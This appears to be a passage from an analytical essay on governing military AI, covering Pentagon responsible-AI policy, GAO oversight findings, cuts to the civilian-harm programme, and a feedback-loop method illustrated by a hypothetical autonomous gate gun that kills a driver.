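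The meaning of "responsible AI" has since shifted. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026) describes a strategy that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued in January 2026. Under it, responsible AI includes using models whose suppliers' terms do not limit lawful military uses. Such limits were the issue in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) adds that Hegseth told the Pentagon's AI office to bring existing policy into line with the strategy. The tenets remain in place, but an official who had to choose between a 2021 memo and the current secretary's strategy would very likely follow the strategy.

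NATO's six AI principles cover lawfulness, responsibility, explainability, reliability, governability and the reduction of bias. The allies adopted them in 2021 and kept them when they revised their AI strategy in 2024. They are political promises, and each government decides how to carry them out. JSP 936, which Britain's Ministry of Defence issued in November 2024 to put its own AI principles into practice, is closer to an order. It requires defence organisations to appoint senior officers for responsible AI and to assess ethical risks throughout a system's life. Like the American directive, it is internal policy, so a minister could change it without a vote in Parliament.

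### A feedback loop from the gate to the ministry

Rules of this kind are most useful if the people who write them learn how they work in practice. TNO researchers designed a method for this, the socio-technical feedback loop. Heijnen and colleagues divide the work into four connected loops. Governance covers laws, policies and weapon reviews. Design turns these and the relevant values into requirements. Development builds and tests the system and trains the organisation around it. Operation covers configuring and using the system and reviewing missions afterwards. The slower loops set limits for the faster ones, and feedback from the faster ones shows when those limits do not work.

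The chapter only outlines how this applies to the gate gun. Suppose a builders' market opens beside the gate on a Monday, and on Thursday morning the gun, firing automatically, kills the driver of a van full of floor tiles.

The operational response comes first, with the commander stopping automatic fire within minutes and the unit securing the log and searching the van. The log shows that the classifier gave 97% confidence because of the low rear axle, and that the gun had required the guard's approval to fire until a fifth vehicle entered the zone, when the software switched it to automatic.

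The engineers in the development loop then rerun the case. They find that the training images included very few harmless vans with heavy loads, a gap they can correct. They also find that one of them had chosen the number five, because the requirements said only that the gun should switch mode "under high workload". Heijnen and colleagues warn against leaving developers to settle moral questions by themselves, because the decisions then lack the support of the people who should have made them. They want developers to have a way to report such conflicts and omissions, so the engineers send the question back to the designers.

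The designers meet guards, lawyers and the base commander, and decide that a heavy workload should no longer switch the gun to automatic mode. They require approval for every shot while the market is open, and ask for concrete blocks to slow the traffic.

Finally, the lawyer who reviewed the gun discovers that the approval was based on light traffic, and that nobody was responsible for reporting a change. The ministry adds a condition that if traffic rises by more than a fifth, automatic fire must stop until someone has reviewed the site. Although nobody has died at the other bases that use the same guns, the ministry applies the condition there too.

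The new condition then goes back to the designers, who write it as a requirement. The engineers build and test a lock that enforces it, and the guards practise with the new arrangement. This could take months, and until then the base depends on the commander's order. If the findings had reached only the engineers, they would have made the classifier better at recognising vans, but the gun would still have switched to automatic when the guard was busiest.

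The incident also fits a gap that Heijnen and colleagues identify between development and operation, when someone has to adapt a finished system to a particular place and mission. They say people often neglect this step and lack methods for it. In this case, someone should have reconfigured the gun at the gate on Monday.

They acknowledge that the method depends on lawyers, soldiers, engineers, manufacturers, campaigners and others working together openly, and that such openness is rare in practice. Some groups may fear losing their independence by taking part, and others may lack the time or money. In the gate case, the supplier would have to admit that its training images were poor, and the commander would have to admit that he had approved automatic fire without asking about the market, though both might prefer to blame the guard.

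They also want to involve people who seldom have a say in military projects, such as those living where an operation takes place. The stallholders could have told the base about the vans. But the attackers may harm people seen helping a foreign army, so few would come to a workshop.

Even willing participants may not be able to say what they value, and their judgements can change with the situation and their role in it. Heijnen and colleagues suggest using scenarios and virtual reality to draw out these values. This may work for guards, who can react to a simulated van, but it is less likely to show how many false alarms they would accept over a year.

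The team does not claim that the loop guarantees ethical behaviour, and was still trying the method on realistic cases when it published the chapter. The gate example clarifies the logic, but there is no published evidence that an army using the loop makes fewer mistakes than one using ordinary incident reviews. The loop also depends on every office having staff to receive reports and the authority to act on them.

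### Ten projects and seven empty posts

GAO's October 2026 review is the best recent evidence on whether such offices exist. GAO asked ten parts of the Pentagon about one AI project each. The projects included systems that identify targets and process surveillance data. The survey ran from June to August 2025, according to EconoTimes.

Four of the ten officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with the responsible AI tenets. Seven said someone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after fielding, and three did not know. Four had not identified any risks in using the system in operations, while six had. The four who had identified none may be the most worrying result, since it is hard to think of a military AI project without such risks. However, KJZZ reports that some of the projects were at an early stage.

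All ten projects had, however, taken at least one step on governance, and nine had set up oversight bodies or begun to. GAO cautioned that ten selected projects can't show how common these problems are among the 378 that the Pentagon had counted by February 2026. The survey recorded what officials said about their projects. GAO did not test the systems, and an official's statement that someone will monitor a system may turn out to be wrong.

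Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's responsible AI division had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026. Of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's 2022 plan for putting its responsible AI tenets into practice, 29 were unfinished in April. A council where offices could share problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and officials from four offices said that more collaboration could have eased difficulties they had during that gap.

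Officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the posts during a reorganisation. GAO notes that since August 2025 the chief AI officer has reported to the under secretary for research and engineering instead of directly to the deputy secretary. The office meant to question AI projects now answers to the official in charge of developing new technology. That could bring its staff closer to the engineers, but it also adds a level of management between staff who raise a warning and the people who could stop a project.

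The Pentagon agreed to give the council a charter and address the staffing problem. GAO confirmed to NPR that, as of 22 October, the Pentagon had done neither.

### The civilian-harm programme

The Pentagon's programme for reducing civilian harm would have supplied many of the records that AI systems need. It began in August 2022 with a plan of 133 actions under 11 objectives, and included a single database for every command's reports of civilian harm. In May 2026 the DoD Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, reported on the programme's progress.

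By February 2025, seven of the 11 objectives were mostly complete and four partly complete. The Army had finished three of the database's five planned test releases, and commands were due to start using it on 1 October. But that month, two senior officials separately proposed shrinking or abolishing parts of the programme. Hegseth had not announced a decision by April 2026, but offices acted as though he had. The Army stopped paying for the database, many of the specialists left or moved to other work, and the steering committee stopped meeting. None of the objectives was complete when the plan's final year ended.

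Two of the losses matter particularly for AI. The plan had funded training in "red teaming", in which independent staff look for reasons why a target might be a mistake, but the Army stopped funding the instructors. Officers need something close to this when a system presents only the reasons for its own recommendation. The plan also required the Joint Staff to standardise the words that intelligence and operations staff use for degrees of certainty, and the inspector general doubted that the Joint Staff's work met this aim. If one headquarters uses "reasonable certainty" for 70% and another for 95%, an engineer can't set a classifier's threshold to match the term.

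Much of this programme is based on statute, unlike the responsible AI tenets. Federal law requires the Pentagon to have a policy on civilian casualties and to run a centre for civilian protection, and the database was meant to serve three of that centre's nine legal purposes. The DoD Inspector General concluded that the Pentagon may not be complying. The under secretary for policy rejected the recommendation to draw up a compliance plan, while the Joint Staff said that offices were still meeting their legal duties. Two days after the report's date, lawmakers at a House Armed Services Committee hearing accused the Pentagon of illegally gutting the programme, according to Army Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* (2026).

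A binding rule is therefore not much use if officials can stop funding the people and tools that carry it out. Congress can respond by attaching conditions to funding, but only after it learns that officials have stopped paying.

In July, The Intercept (2026) described another report that the Pentagon had scrapped the database and was developing an AI assistant to speed up assessments of civilian harm. An assistant could save analysts time by sorting complaints and finding relevant strike reports. It could not replace a visit to the site, and it would have less to search without the database. If it were trained on past assessments made from the air, it would probably also reject valid claims.

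### Speed and unseen errors

Hegseth argued in a speech in January that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". He complained that staffing and committee cycles last months or years. People do die because of delays. If attackers drive a bomb at the gate every ten days, four more weeks of testing mean about three more attacks before the gun is in use.

The inspector general's report supports part of his complaint. The civilian-harm plan came out in August 2022, but the steering committee did not decide which office was responsible for each action until December 2024, and for some actions it named only "combatant commands". Two years of meetings that leave no one responsible for a task delay the work without making anyone safer. The tracking system relied on offices to report their own progress, and one official called the data incomplete and inaccurate.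 The Joint Staff replied that it had checked the commands' reports.

GAO argues that responsible practices speed up the adoption of AI. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* reports GAO's warning that the missing staff and charter could slow fielding. This is plausible, because soldiers may refuse to use a system they don't trust, and engineers can fix a fault more cheaply before they build thousands of copies. But the Pentagon stated the same premise in 2022, and GAO does not compare how quickly projects with good and bad oversight reached the field.

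The evidence on testing is a little better. MeriTalk's *GAO Flags Gaps in DOD Testing Policies* describes an earlier GAO report that compared Pentagon policy with the practice of companies that bring complex products to market quickly. Those companies involve testers from the start and test repeatedly, so they find serious faults early. The comparison is imperfect because companies do not have an enemy trying to defeat their products, but it suggests that much of the delay comes from testing late rather than from testing itself.

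The case for monitoring is strongest where mistakes are hard to see. If the gate gun fired at every false alarm, it would hit ten harmless vehicles on the first day, and the guards would switch it off without needing an audit. When a force strikes from the air and nobody visits the site, a mistake can go on repeating. The expected number of wrong strikes before anyone notices is

$$N=r\,e\,T$$

where $r$ is the number of strikes a day, $e$ is the share that are wrong and $T$ is the number of days until someone discovers the fault. With 10 strikes a day, an error rate of 10% and 30 days to discovery, the force makes 30 wrong strikes. If AI doubles the pace to 20 a day, it makes 60, unless the force also finds the fault in half the time. A military that wants to act faster therefore needs faster monitoring than it had before, and the Pentagon has been cutting back the staff and records that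 would provide it.

The duties also differ in how much they delay a system. Logging runs automatically once engineers have built it. Lawyers and testers can do much of their work during development if they join early enough. Investigations on the ground are slow and sometimes dangerous, but they don't delay fielding because they happen afterwards. The main delays come from late testing, unfilled posts and committees without clear powers, and the Pentagon could reduce all of these without giving up the records. Before fielding a system, the Pentagon could also decide who will monitor it, which three of the ten officials in GAO's survey might have found useful.
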